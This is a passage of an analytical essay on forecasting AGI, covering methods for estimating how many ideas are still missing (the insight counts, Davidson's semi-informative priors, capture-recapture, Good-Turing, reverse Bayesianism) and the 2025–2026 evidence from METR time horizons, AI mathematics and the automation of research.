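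Hindsight makes the critics look more precise than they were. Dreyfus listed three human abilities that he thought digital computers could not have, one of which was telling the essential from the inessential. A reader today might see the attention mechanism in that phrase, but no engineer in 1965 could have built it from his description. *AI prediction case study 2 Dreyfus's Artificial Alchemy* quotes the historian Daniel Crevier's judgement that time had proved the accuracy of "some of Dreyfus's comments", but the accurate ones are easy to pick out now. Muehlhauser guesses that he would have found Dreyfus persuasive at the time, but says he can't be confident. A fair test would record who named which requirement, how precisely and how confidently, before anyone knew the result.

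A machine can pass a test without having the ability the test was meant to measure. Computers mastered chess without human-like judgement, and they passed the Winograd questions before most researchers were willing to credit machines with common sense. Such results show that the test did not require the ability, but AGI may still need it. Some of the dissolved barriers that Amodei counts were probably only bad tests. Sceptics, however, may be tempted to call a test bad as soon as a machine passes it. New questions of the same kind, such as those in WinoGrande, can help to show whether the test was bad, and so can checking whether a system that passes can also do the work the test was supposed to represent.

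The cases do provide some evidence about the identification probability. People could usually describe what machines could not do, but they seldom described the remedy, as Stanford's history of science would lead one to expect. Of the critics in these cases, only Minsky and Papert proved in advance that the methods of the day were inadequate, and their mathematical proof applied to networks with a single layer of adjustable weights. The proof was sound, but many people took it as a reason to give up on networks with more layers, which it did not cover. The other critics had only examples, analogies and unfinished arguments, even when they were right that something was missing.

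## Estimating how many ideas are missing

Nobody can determine from the history of AI how many obstacles remain, but several forecasters have tried to estimate the number or at least allow for it. Their methods require an assumption about ideas nobody has had yet, and that assumption usually affects the result more than the data does.

### Counting past insights

In 2018 the Median Group, a small research organisation, compiled a timeline of the insights behind current AI, going back to China's Han dynasty. The group defined an insight as an advance in understanding that lets a machine do more without using more resources, in order to exclude gains from computing power. It also built a forecasting model on the premise that AI advances as people accumulate insights.

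The model starts with a probability distribution over the share of the necessary insights that people have already found. Users can enter their own or choose a Pareto distribution, which gives extremely large values a relatively high probability. The model assumes that people find insights at a steady rate. To estimate this rate, the group fitted a straight line to discoveries since 1945 that it judged at least as significant as the LSTM (long short-term memory, a 1997 design for networks that process sequences).

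Epoch AI, a research organisation that reviewed the main AI forecasting models, lists the results as a 4% chance of AGI by 2030, 8% by 2050 and 15% by 2100. The median date is after the year 3000.

A Pareto distribution can easily produce such a distant median. Let *N* be the number of insights AGI needs and *n* the number people have found. The probability that *N* is more than *k* times *n* is then

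*P*(*N* > *kn*) = *k*^(−*a*)

where a smaller *a* makes very large values of *N* more likely. Suppose *a* is 0.2, and the field would need 60 years to find as many insights again as it already has. The chance that AGI needs no more than twice the present stock is 1 − 2^(−0.2), or 13%, so that is the chance of AGI within 60 years. To reach 50%, the stock has to grow 32-fold, which takes 1,860 years. These settings are illustrative, but if the clock starts in 2018 they give 8% by 2050 and 16% by 2100, close to the published results.

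With these settings, there is a 63% chance that people have found less than a tenth of the insights AGI needs. The historical record can't support or refute that belief, because it only contains evidence about how often people have insights, not how many more they need.

Even the rate of discovery is uncertain. It may fall if people found the easiest insights first, or rise as more researchers join the field. Counting and dating insights is also hard. Belief propagation, which calculates probabilities by passing messages around a network, is an example. Robert Gallager published a version in 1962 for correcting errors in transmitted data. Judea Pearl proposed it in 1982 as a general method for reasoning with probabilities, and other researchers recognised only in 1996 that the two methods were the same. A timeline could reasonably count this as one insight or two, and date it to any of those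 years.

When Epoch AI's staff averaged the forecasts, they gave the insight model a weight of 0.03 and Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" model a weight of 0.50. Cotra's model estimates how much computing power AGI needs by comparison with the brain, and its median date for AGI is 2052. Epoch AI suggests that a high probability on dates centuries away most likely represents futures in which AGI needs several unforeseen breakthroughs. Models with earlier dates mostly extrapolate inputs that people already understand. So the large gap between the two kinds of model comes partly from different assumptions about unknown ideas.

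The insight model fits events since 2018 poorly because it leaves out computing power, which has produced so much of the progress. Tillman (2026), in *Two kinds of test-time scaling*, argues that general progress has probably accelerated because developers now let models use more computation when they answer, mainly by training them to reason at length. If this counts as an insight, it adds one entry to a list that was already growing steadily, so the forecast hardly changes. But if reasoning models brought AGI much closer, then some insights are worth many others, and the share already found is probably larger than the Pareto distribution suggests. The forecast needs no such change if the models improved at tasks that have little to do with general intelligence.

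### Counting years of failure

In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021), Tom Davidson, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, tried to avoid judging how much work remains. He imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956, when AI research began, and received only annual updates on the amount of research and whether AGI existed yet. He then asked what probability this person should assign to AGI by 2036.

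He treated each year as a trial with the same unknown chance of success. The traditional way to estimate such a chance is Laplace's rule of succession, which adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record. After 64 years of failure, the chance of success in the next year is 1/66, and the chance by 2036 is about 20%. But as Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) points out, the rule also implies that researchers in 1956 should have given AGI a 50% chance of arriving within a year and a 91% chance within ten years.

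Davidson therefore replaced the 50% with a first-trial probability, the chance that a reasonable person would have given to success in the first year. If this is 1/*X*, the chance of AGI within the next *m* years, after *n* years of failure, is

*P* = *m* / (*X* + *n* + *m* − 1)

in the version he preferred. He considered how long it had taken to develop other ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field was trying to build, and how often technologies had transformed work and society. He settled on a range from 1/1,000 to 1/100, with 1/300 as his central value. Setting *X* to 300, *n* to 64 and *m* to 16 gives 4%.

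He also tried counting each 1% increase in the total work done by AI researchers as a trial, instead of each year, which gave 8%. Counting each 1% increase in the computing power used for the largest AI system gave 15%. Both inputs were growing quickly, so he expected many trials before 2036. His overall estimate was 8%, after giving each of the three versions a starting weight of 30% and the possibility that AGI is impossible the other 10%. Other assumptions he found plausible gave estimates from 1% to 18%.

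The 64 years of failure lower the chance of success in the following year only from 1/300 to 1/364. In this framework, someone who puts the probability of AGI by 2036 far below 5% must have expected, even before research began, that AGI would take hundreds or thousands of years. This is a useful reply to people who think the field's long record of failure shows that AGI must be far away.

The calculation doesn't represent missing ideas separately, because the first-trial probability covers everything AGI might need. Davidson also examined models in which AGI requires several separate achievements. These models made AGI much less likely in the first few decades of research, but their results for 2036 were similar because he made no assumption about how many of the achievements were complete by 2020. A forecaster who wants to know how many ideas are missing would have to supply the number already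 complete.

The framework also does not account for progress short of AGI, such as language models. After five more years without AGI, the calendar-year version gives a 2.9% chance by 2036 instead of 4.2%, almost entirely because fewer years are left. Davidson intended the result as a starting point to be adjusted for other evidence, and there has been considerable evidence since 2021. He later built a different model based on computing power and the automation of research, which pointed to AGI in 2040 with his settings. According to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), computing power and algorithms then both improved faster than he expected, and the same model with updated data points to the late 2020s or early 2030s.

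### Combining several possible numbers

TsviBT's mixture of Erlang distributions makes the number of missing ideas explicit, and a forecaster can include zero among the possible numbers.

Suppose researchers find one such idea every five years on average, and engineers can finish the remaining work within five years if no ideas are missing. The last column shows what happens if automated research or something else doubles the rate of discovery.

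| Missing ideas | Forecaster's probability | Chance of AGI within five years | Chance if discovery is twice as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.3 | 100% | 100% |
| One | 0.3 | 63% | 86% |
| Three | 0.4 | 8% | 32% |
| Weighted average | | 52% | 69% |

More than half of the 52% comes from the possibility that nothing is missing. Faster discovery can't affect that part, so doubling the speed of research adds only 17 points. If ideas came once every 20 years instead, the average would fall to 37%.

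The 8% figure also depends on the assumption that the ideas must come in sequence. If three groups could each look for a different idea at the same time, and each group took five years on average, the chance of finding all three within five years would be 25%. TsviBT expects many of the ideas to come in sequence, which would put the chance nearer to 8%.

The same calculation helps with TsviBT's complaint about some AGI forecasts. Some forecasters think AGI is very likely in the next few years, but that if it doesn't arrive by about 2030, it will probably take much longer. He can't see why the chance per year should drop so sharply, because an idea can always take longer than expected to find, build or apply to the right problem.

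Suppose that five years pass without AGI in the example above. The forecaster now knows that something was missing, though some of the missing ideas may have been found since. Her probability of AGI in the next five years is 35%, down from 52% for the first five. If she had been certain from the start that something was missing, her probability would have risen from 32% to 35%. The whole drop comes from ruling out that current methods were enough, which she had given a probability of 0.3.

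So a forecast like this makes sense for someone who thinks scaling may be sufficient, but much less sense for someone who is sure that AGI needs a new idea. TsviBT is also right that the drop should be gradual, since nobody knows that the engineering will take exactly five years.

### Comparing two lists

Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them and putting them back, then counting the marked ones in a second catch. This method, called capture-recapture, could in principle work on requirements for AGI. If two groups of researchers independently list what they think current AI lacks, the overlap between their lists is a clue to how much both have left out.

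Suppose the first group names ten requirements and the second names eight, of which five are also on the first list. The first group found five of the second group's eight, so it probably found about five-eighths of all the requirements there are. The estimated total is

10 × 8 / 5 = 16

Between them, the groups have named 10 + 8 − 5 = 13, which leaves three unnamed.

This works only if the groups choose independently and every requirement is equally easy to think of. AI researchers have too much in common to choose independently, so their lists will overlap more than independent lists would. This lowers the estimate, and two groups that overlook the same requirements could produce identical lists and conclude that nothing is missing.

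Requirements also differ in how easy they are to think of. Suppose AGI has 10 obvious requirements and 30 obscure ones. Each group has an 80% chance of naming each obvious requirement and a 10% chance of naming each obscure one. On average, each group names 11, and 6.7 of these are on both lists. The estimated total is 11 × 11 / 6.7, or about 18, but the true total is 40. The groups would think they had missed about 3 requirements when they had missed about 25.

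An idea that nobody can yet conceive has no chance of being on either list. The two groups would produce the same lists, and the same estimate of 16, whether there were no such ideas or 100. Such an estimate is therefore at best a lower bound on the number of requirements.

The estimate can also be too high. One group may write "continual learning" where the other writes "long-term memory" and mean the same thing. If two of the seemingly different items in the first example were really the same, the groups would have seven in common, and the estimate would be 11.4 requirements in all, of which they had named 11. Some of the items may also be unnecessary. Capture-recapture estimates how many more candidates the groups might propose, and estimating the number of missing ingredients from that would require knowing which candidates AGI really needs.

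### How often something new turns up

In 1953 the statistician I. J. Good published a related method that he credited to Alan Turing. The Good-Turing estimate gives the chance that the next observation will be of a kind not yet seen, which is the number of kinds seen exactly once divided by the total number of observations. If a birdwatcher has recorded 50 birds and six species appear only once in her notes, the chance that the next bird belongs to a species she hasn't recorded is about 6/50, or 12%. Species she has seen only once suggest that there are others she has just missed.

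Researchers could apply this to AI systems by taking 50 projects that a model failed to finish, working out the cause of each failure, and counting the causes that occurred only once. This would quantify Mateusz's argument about undiscovered shortcomings. The estimate will be low if critics keep returning to the same few problems and high if nearly every complaint is new.

Hassabis's four lists from 2025 and 2026 allow a rough estimate. If reasoning and planning count separately, the lists contain 18 mentions of eight different things. Only two, world models and more efficient context windows, appear just once. They account for 2/18 of the mentions, or about 11%, which is also the estimated chance that the next thing he mentions will be new. This is a fair estimate for his next interview but much weaker evidence about what intelligence requires, because his answers aren't independent observations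 and he can mention only what he has already thought of.

A larger sample of real failures would be better, but the estimate would still apply only to the next observation of the same kind as the earlier ones. If all 50 projects would take a person a week, the estimate covers only week-long projects.

Another difficulty with AI is that somebody has to identify the cause of each failure. A researcher who has never thought of the true cause will probably blame something familiar, such as poor memory. The researcher then records the failure as another example of a known problem, which lowers the estimate of missing ideas when it should have raised it.

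### Allowances in AI 2027 and its successor

Kokotajlo and Lifland belong to the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that became well known in April 2025 for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI rapidly takes over AI research. The group published two versions of a timelines model with the scenario. One extended the trend in the length of tasks that AI can complete, and the other used the "benchmarks and gaps" method.

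When Lifland outlined that method, he began with RE-Bench, a set of research engineering tasks, and gave even odds that AI would reach the top of its scale by the end of 2025. He then listed the four most important gaps between doing well on it and making algorithms improve five times as fast:

- tasks that take people much longer
- tasks with poorer feedback
- large codebases
- the need to be much cheaper or faster than people

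He added that forecasters should also take unknown gaps into account, but he gave no figure for them in the outline.

The group's later figures do allow for unknown factors. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* separates the models' outputs from "all-things-considered" forecasts, which include further adjustments. The earlier model's median date for superhuman coding was December 2028, but Lifland's own median was 2030 because he intuitively allowed more time for unknown unknowns.

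He did this again with the December 2025 model, moving his median for the full automation of coding from late 2030 to mid-2032. His main reasons were unknown mistakes and limitations in the model, and a possible shortage of training data. He adjusted less for unknown mistakes than before because the group had tested the new model more thoroughly.

The allowance of a year and a half becomes much larger at the late end of the forecast. Lifland gave a 10% chance that AI would take until after 2085, whereas the corresponding date in the model was 2062. Kokotajlo left his median unchanged and widened the range in both directions, including a 6% chance that there would still be no AGI in 2050. Widening the range seems the more natural way to allow for an unknown idea, because the delay could be anything from zero, if nothing is missing, to decades.

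Neither adjustment estimates how likely AGI is to need an idea nobody has had. Lifland's covers every way the model could be wrong, including ordinary errors, and the earlier model had some. It treated software research as if it never became harder, and a bug exaggerated how much AI would speed up research before coding was fully automated. Corrections and other improvements moved the group's median by about three to five years, more than Lifland had allowed.

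Even if his whole allowance is for missing ideas, it also implies fairly little about them. If an unlisted idea took five years on average to find, a 30% chance of needing one would delay the expected date by a year and a half. New evidence can easily shift a forecast by that much, making the adjustment hard to detect. Three months after releasing the model, the AI Futures Project reported that Kokotajlo's median for automated coding had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's had moved by a similar amount.

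The group can reply that its method already includes some unknown ideas. The method relies mainly on the trend in how long a task AI can complete, as measured by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. This trend has continued partly because researchers kept having new ideas, including the training methods behind reasoning models. Anyone who extends it therefore assumes that similarly important ideas will keep arriving at the same rate, without having to say what they are. The reply is reasonable, but it covers only the ideas needed to keep the trend going, so it would miss an idea that AGI needs but coding doesn't.

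Kokotajlo wondered whether to treat new paradigms as a yearly chance that the slope of the trend will change. He also thought continual learning and learning from little data were especially plausible limitations, though he wasn't sure that AI needed to overcome either of them to automate AI research.

### When somebody thinks of a new possibility

Bayes' rule applies to possibilities a forecaster already has in mind, but doesn't cover what to do when somebody mentions one she has never considered. Her probabilities already add up to one, so she has to lower some of them to assign a probability to the new possibility, even though she has learned no new fact about AI.

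In 2013 the economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed a rule for this, which they called reverse Bayesianism. In ordinary Bayesian reasoning, a person who rules out one possibility shares its probability among the others in proportion to what they already had. In reverse Bayesianism, she takes the probability for the new possibility from the old ones in the same way. For any two old possibilities *A* and *B*,

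*P*′(*A*) / *P*′(*B*) = *P*(*A*) / *P*(*B*)

where *P* is her probability before she hears of the new possibility and *P*′ is her probability afterwards.

Suppose a forecaster assigns a probability of 0.4 to AI missing nothing, 0.4 to it lacking only continual learning, and 0.2 to it lacking only a way to learn from less data. A colleague then describes a different ingredient, and she gives it 0.1. The other three probabilities shrink to 0.36, 0.36 and 0.18, so the first possibility is still twice as likely as the third.

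The rule fixes only the ratios. She has to choose the 0.1 herself, and this choice lowers her probability that nothing is missing even though nobody has found evidence that something is. If every new suggestion lowers that probability, she should suspect that it was too high from the start.

She could have avoided some of this by giving 0.1 to "something else" from the start. Her colleague's suggestion could then take its probability from that catch-all, and the others would stay as they were. Karni and Vierø extended their theory in 2017 to people who expect to discover things they can't yet describe. Such a person also has to decide how a discovery should change the catch-all. It might shrink, because there is one fewer thing left to find. But if the discovery surprised her, she might conclude that her list was worse than she thought and make the catch-all larger. The Good-Turing estimate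 also rises with each new kind of observation.

The philosophers Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson have objected that a new possibility sometimes changes the relative plausibility of the old ones. This happens with AI. Suppose the forecaster had never considered that a model might replace continual learning by reading its notes in a very long context window. When Amodei or Greenblatt suggests this, she should move some probability from "continual learning is missing" to "nothing is missing", which changes their ratio. The rule is a sensible default when the new possibility is irrelevant to the old ones, but suggestions about substitutes are usually relevant, and much of the dispute over missing ingredients concerns substitutes.

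### Two insights away

One objection to all these estimates is that nobody can know how many insights away AGI is. A commenter on TsviBT's 2023 essay thought a person could reasonably use a kind of qualitative reasoning to estimate how likely AGI was to be two insights away, rather than one or many. TsviBT denied this, saying he had no idea how the commenter or anyone else thought they could do it, although he admitted that his puzzlement was a reason not to be too confident.

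He is right that nobody can count ideas that don't exist yet, but anyone who forecasts AGI, as he does, makes some assumption about how many are missing. If researchers find one idea every five years on average and each depends on the last, the median wait is about 3.5 years for one idea, 8.4 for two, 13.4 for three and 23.4 for five. A forecaster who gives even odds of AGI within eight years, and who thinks ideas are the main thing missing, is reasoning roughly as if two remain.

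A forecast alone doesn't determine how many ideas are missing, because a few rare ideas take as long to find as many common ones. TsviBT's median of 2075 was 52 years away when he gave it. That fits about 11 missing ideas if researchers find one every five years, or three if they find one every 20 years. He could hold either view or give some weight to both, but his median is inconsistent with thinking that AI is probably missing only one idea of a kind researchers find every few years.

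The number of missing ideas that a forecast implies may still reflect little more than the forecaster's mood. In his debate with TsviBT, Demski said that his median for superintelligence was decades away if he had recently been talking to TsviBT, and less than ten years away if he had been talking to Kokotajlo. At one idea every five years, the first forecast implies at least four missing ideas and the second implies one or two.

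## What the systems of 2025 and 2026 show

All three positions predict that AI will keep improving at tasks people can specify and check. They differ about original research. If AI lacks nothing, its research should improve as its other abilities do, perhaps a year or two later, without any new idea. If AI lacks ideas that nobody can state, its research should stay poor while its scores on specified tasks keep rising. If people will soon supply what is missing, its research should stay poor until developers change their methods in some identifiable way, and then improve quickly.

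Even a steep rise in scores on a specified task therefore can't show which of these positions is right. It is evidence only against the prediction that current methods would stall on such tasks.

### Tasks that a computer can mark

METR rates AI agents by their time horizon, the length of task at which an agent succeeds half the time. It runs each agent on more than a hundred automatically scored tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR has paid skilled professionals to do most of these tasks, so it knows roughly how long they take a person. It then fits a curve relating the agent's chance of success to how long the task takes a person, and finds where the curve crosses 50%.

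In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR introduced the measure and found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, which is 3.3-fold growth a year. Growth has since been faster. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives horizons of 4 minutes for GPT-4 (March 2023), 3 hours for GPT-5 (August 2025) and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026). According to the forum post *METR Time Horizons*, recent horizons have doubled about every three and a half months, or grown roughly tenfold a year. In Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, a METR employee reports that their mid-January software forecasts for 2026 looked much too conservative a month later.

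The figures depend on the choice of tasks. When METR (2026) revised its task set in January, the estimated doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89 for the same models. The new set lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%. Estimates are also very imprecise for the best models, which solve nearly everything in the set. Lee notes that the confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours. By May, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

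In November 2026, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which gives results from a new set of much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report by The Information that models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that time horizons are doubling every 3.6 months.

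Mathematics scores rose even faster. When Epoch AI launched Tier 4, the hardest set of problems in its FrontierMath benchmark, in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of them. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that by September 2026 GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% and then solved the last problem that no AI had solved. The two scores are not strictly comparable, because Epoch had meanwhile corrected errors in 42% of FrontierMath's problems and reduced Tier 4 from 50 problems to 43, but errors on that scale can't explain most of the rise. OpenAI's internal version of Epoch's broader index, which combines many benchmarks, shows leading models gaining 16.4 points a year since August 2025, compared with Epoch's own estimate of 14 since late 2024 (*ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026)).

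Critics mostly accept that these scores have risen but dispute what they mean. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus objects that succeeding half the time is a low bar. He also attributes much of the recent gain to code interpreters and other conventional software attached to the models. If he is right, scaling explains less of the gain than it seems to, and developers have already used this software to supply part of what the models lacked.

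### The same agents at work

OpenAI also estimates how often coding agents finish its researchers' assignments without help. According to *Research acceleration*, its November 2026 update, success rose between March and October from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% at writing code for the systems that serve finished models to users. OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed which tasks they hand over, as Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) notes.

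We can convert these percentages into rough time horizons by fitting a curve like METR's to them, taking 2.8 and 5.7 hours as the midpoints of the two ranges. The length of task that agents complete 50% of the time then rises from about 50 minutes in March to 2.2 hours in October, doubling every five months. But the length they complete 80% of the time rises only from about 13 minutes to 16.

Two points are too few to determine a curve, but the writer Ramez Naam reached a similar conclusion from OpenAI's data. His *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* puts the 80% horizon at about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after allowing for ambiguous assignments and faulty tools, and at about nine minutes at Google. He calculates that extrapolating from benchmarks would give horizons 33 and 41 times as long, and he thinks the gap is growing.

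This is a serious problem for anyone who treats METR's horizons as a forecast of what AI can do in a workplace. It is weaker evidence of a missing idea about intelligence, because few 16-minute tasks call for original thought. When an agent fails one in five of them, the failures are more likely to come from misreading the request or lacking some unwritten fact about the project.

People who do know such facts work much faster. METR's testers start each task without that background, like a new employee or a freelancer, and Naam reports estimates that an expert in the field could be up to ten times faster. A task that takes METR's testers a 40-hour week might take an insider four hours. That would account for most of the difference between a horizon of one week on METR's tasks and one of 2.2 hours at OpenAI.

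But the insider is faster because she has learned from earlier work on similar projects, and Patel complains that models don't learn this way. METR compares models with newcomers to be fair to both. That comparison leaves out the advantage people gain from experience, so a model could do very well on METR's tasks without continual learning.

### Mathematics that nobody had done before

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. The same model was behind OpenAI's September claim about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. The manuscripts include a proof of one case of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026).

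Many of the manuscripts come with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI warned that the results without such proofs could contain errors. A Lean proof is very strong evidence that an argument is valid, but someone still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the claim in the manuscript. Lean also can't check whether a result is new or interesting.

The problems left by Paul Erdős show why novelty needs a separate check. In October 2025 an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved ten of them. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists the problems, replied that he marks a problem "open" when he doesn't know of a solution, and that GPT-5 had found published solutions he had missed. Three months later, GPT-5.2 and a proof-writing system called Aristotle solved problem 728 with little human help. The mathematician Terence Tao said nobody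 had found the result in the existing literature, though people had found similar results proved by similar methods. In *主張：「超知能」近づく*, Gebru and Bender say more broadly that experts found the mathematical results companies promoted in 2026 less novel than they had seemed.

If even a modest share of the 722 manuscripts is both correct and new, AI can produce original results in at least one field. This would refute the claim that models can only repeat what people have written. TsviBT's stricter test is whether mathematicians take concepts from models' work and build on them. The manuscripts may contain such concepts, but finding out will take longer than checking the proofs.

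Mathematics is also unusual because a researcher can check a finished proof without running an experiment or waiting for a result. A model can therefore try an enormous number of approaches and keep the ones that work. Demski would expect training on checkable answers to produce this kind of success, which doesn't show how well models do when nobody can check the answer.

### Research without an answer key

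METR's new tests include some work of this kind. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its own researchers judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). METR also asked models to score philosophical arguments, and the models did worse than people.

Kirgis and colleagues ran a more direct test in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026). They gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers intended for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A further run on one of the questions with GPT-5.6 Sol had much the same outcome. Two cases are very few, and people who have already answered a question may judge a different answer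 harshly. Still, the agents failed at the part of the work where the second position predicts failure.

METR has also measured the cost of small discoveries. In the NanoGPT speedrun, volunteers compete to train a small language model as quickly as possible, and since May 2024 they have cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports METR's estimate that people spend about 16 hours, or $2,500, on each 1% improvement, mostly on ideas that don't work. METR then gave six AI models up to $10,000 per attempt to beat the March 2026 record.

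At the human rate, $10,000 buys an improvement of about 4%. The best model, Claude Opus 4.8, managed about 1.5%, and GPT-5.5 about 1%. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, both from 2025, achieved nothing that held up when METR checked. The competition's maintainer considered about 70% of the AI-generated ideas usable in principle but thought many were not very original. The newer models were clearly better than the older ones, as expected under the first position, but they still fell well short of people on a task with an unambiguous score. So the difficulty of marking answers can't fully explain models' weakness in research.

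OpenAI's pretraining researchers credited people with every central idea they named for GPT-6 Astra, released in September, and said models had helped carry those ideas out. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, some of them described working out ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One credited Codex with key insights, and another said his idea worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers in post-training and safety monitoring credited people with all the ideas they named for both models, according to Infobae.

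These are a few people's recollections, and an idea that emerges from a conversation is hard to credit to either participant. But the recollections are better evidence about original thought than a benchmark score, because the ideas were good enough for OpenAI to use. If the same teams credit models with more central ideas in each new release, the second position will become harder to defend. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reported that agents at OpenAI still did very little high-level planning in the summer of 2026.

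### Has AI made AI research faster?

Anthropic estimates that the share of its AI research that Claude "leads" under human supervision rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August, though it used its own models to make the ratings. A large rise in automation need not mean that discoveries come much faster. According to Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI*, Anthropic said in its August risk report that it did not believe its models were yet speeding up research enough to make two years of progress in one.

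METR then spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. METR's November report contradicts, or at least supersedes, Anthropic's statement. On Anthropic's own index of benchmark scores, the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 (The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*). METR's overall estimate was that progress had become about twice as fast, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and it attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to AI.

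METR acknowledged weaknesses in this estimate. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, and progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent rate look higher by comparison (Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026)). Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most useful, and that METR's own researchers disagreed on some points. Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who think increased spending and other inputs explain much of the acceleration.

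Staff estimates are even weaker evidence. Employees told METR that the latest internal model made them about 12 times as productive, which is hard to reconcile with a company improving its models only twice as fast. In May, METR (2026) had already criticised Anthropic for relying on a staff survey in an earlier risk report, partly because people find it hard to give well-calibrated answers to such questions.

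If the doubling is real, it supports the third position more than the others. But METR heard that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people, so the doubling may do little for a search that depends on somebody having a new idea. METR also saw no evidence of a bottleneck that would stop further progress in the next 12 months, though it wasn't confident of this. This failed search deserves some weight because the people who did it had unusually good access. But METR was looking for obstacles to better models over one year, and models could keep improving for that long while still lacking something that AGI needs.

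### Continual learning after Patel's complaint

Researchers have published several ways to let a language model keep learning. In October 2025, Jessy Lin and colleagues reduced catastrophic forgetting in a model of about 1.3 billion parameters (*Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*). Their model has a large bank of memory slots, and they updated only the slots that a new fact used much more than ordinary text did. Learning a set of new facts this way lowered the model's score on an older set of questions by 11%, compared with 89% when they taught a model the same facts by adjusting all its parameters.

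Two months later, in *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context*, Arnuv Tandon and colleagues trained models of up to 3 billion parameters to keep adjusting some of their parameters as they read. The model absorbs a text into its parameters instead of looking back over every word, which replaces part of the context window. The largest model predicted long texts about as well as a standard one and was 2.7 times faster on 128,000 tokens, roughly the length of a long novel. It was much worse at retrieving specific details from the text.

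Both experiments made progress on known problems, but they used models far smaller than the leading commercial ones. Lin's group tested whether a model could learn facts without forgetting others, and Tandon's group mainly tested how well a model predicted text. Neither group tested whether a model could improve over months of coaching, so the results don't show that developers have overcome the shortfall Patel described. They do make it more plausible that developers can overcome it by improving existing methods.

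A fair test of Patel's claim would give a model and a person the same job for six months, with the same feedback, and compare how much each improved. It should include a version of the model that keeps written notes but whose parameters stay fixed. If that version improved as much as the person, continual learning would not be a missing ingredient for that job.

### The missing update

TsviBT thinks that when a language model does something impressive, people should conclude both that it is more generally intelligent than they had thought and that the task needed less general intelligence than they had thought. He says they draw only the first conclusion, and he calls the second the missing update.

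He is right that both conclusions follow. Suppose a forecaster gives a 20% chance that a model has general intelligence and an 80% chance that a certain task requires it. She treats the two questions as independent and assumes that the model will succeed unless the task requires general intelligence and the model lacks it. The chance of success is 1 − 0.8 × 0.8, or 36%. If the model succeeds, the probability that it has general intelligence rises from 20% to 56% (0.2 / 0.36), and the probability that the task required general intelligence falls from 80% to 44% (0.8 × 0.2 / 0.36).

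People on the other side can reply that the second update can't keep explaining away repeated successes. If a forecaster thought that each of three tasks separately had an 80% chance of requiring general intelligence, and the model succeeds at all three, the probability that the model has it rises to 97%, because the model could lack it only if none of the three tasks required it.

This reply works only if the tasks are different enough. Suppose all three are mathematical problems with checkable answers, and either all of them require general intelligence or none does. The second and third successes then add no evidence, and the probability stays at 56%. TsviBT thinks that models do well on tasks that are short, easy to score and well represented in their training data, so he can count many successes as one. His opponents can point out that Deep Blue could only play chess, whereas a single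 language model can translate, write programs and prove theorems, which is hard to explain if each ability depends on its own shortcut.

Declining to update after a success becomes an excuse when someone does it every time but never says beforehand which tasks require general intelligence. The forecaster has to set her 80% before she sees the result. If she would have given a low figure for every task, she could learn little about the model from either success or failure. A sceptic who cites the useless evaluations that AI models designed for METR as a sign that something is missing must therefore be willing to count useful ones as evidence against that view.

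TsviBT has named some tests in advance, so his view can be tested to some extent, but he has also left himself room to discount a good result. He could make his view easier to test by stating now, as a probability, what he would believe if mathematicians began to adopt models' concepts.

### Why benchmarks say little about unlisted requirements

Benchmark designers can discover that a model lacks an ability they expected it to need, but they rarely discover a requirement they never considered, because they have to think of an ability before testing for it. They also have to be able to mark the answers, which further limits what they can test. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes METR's own list of ways its original tasks differ from real ones: scoring is automatic, no other agents are involved, few tasks require careful use of a limited resource, and few penalize mistakes.

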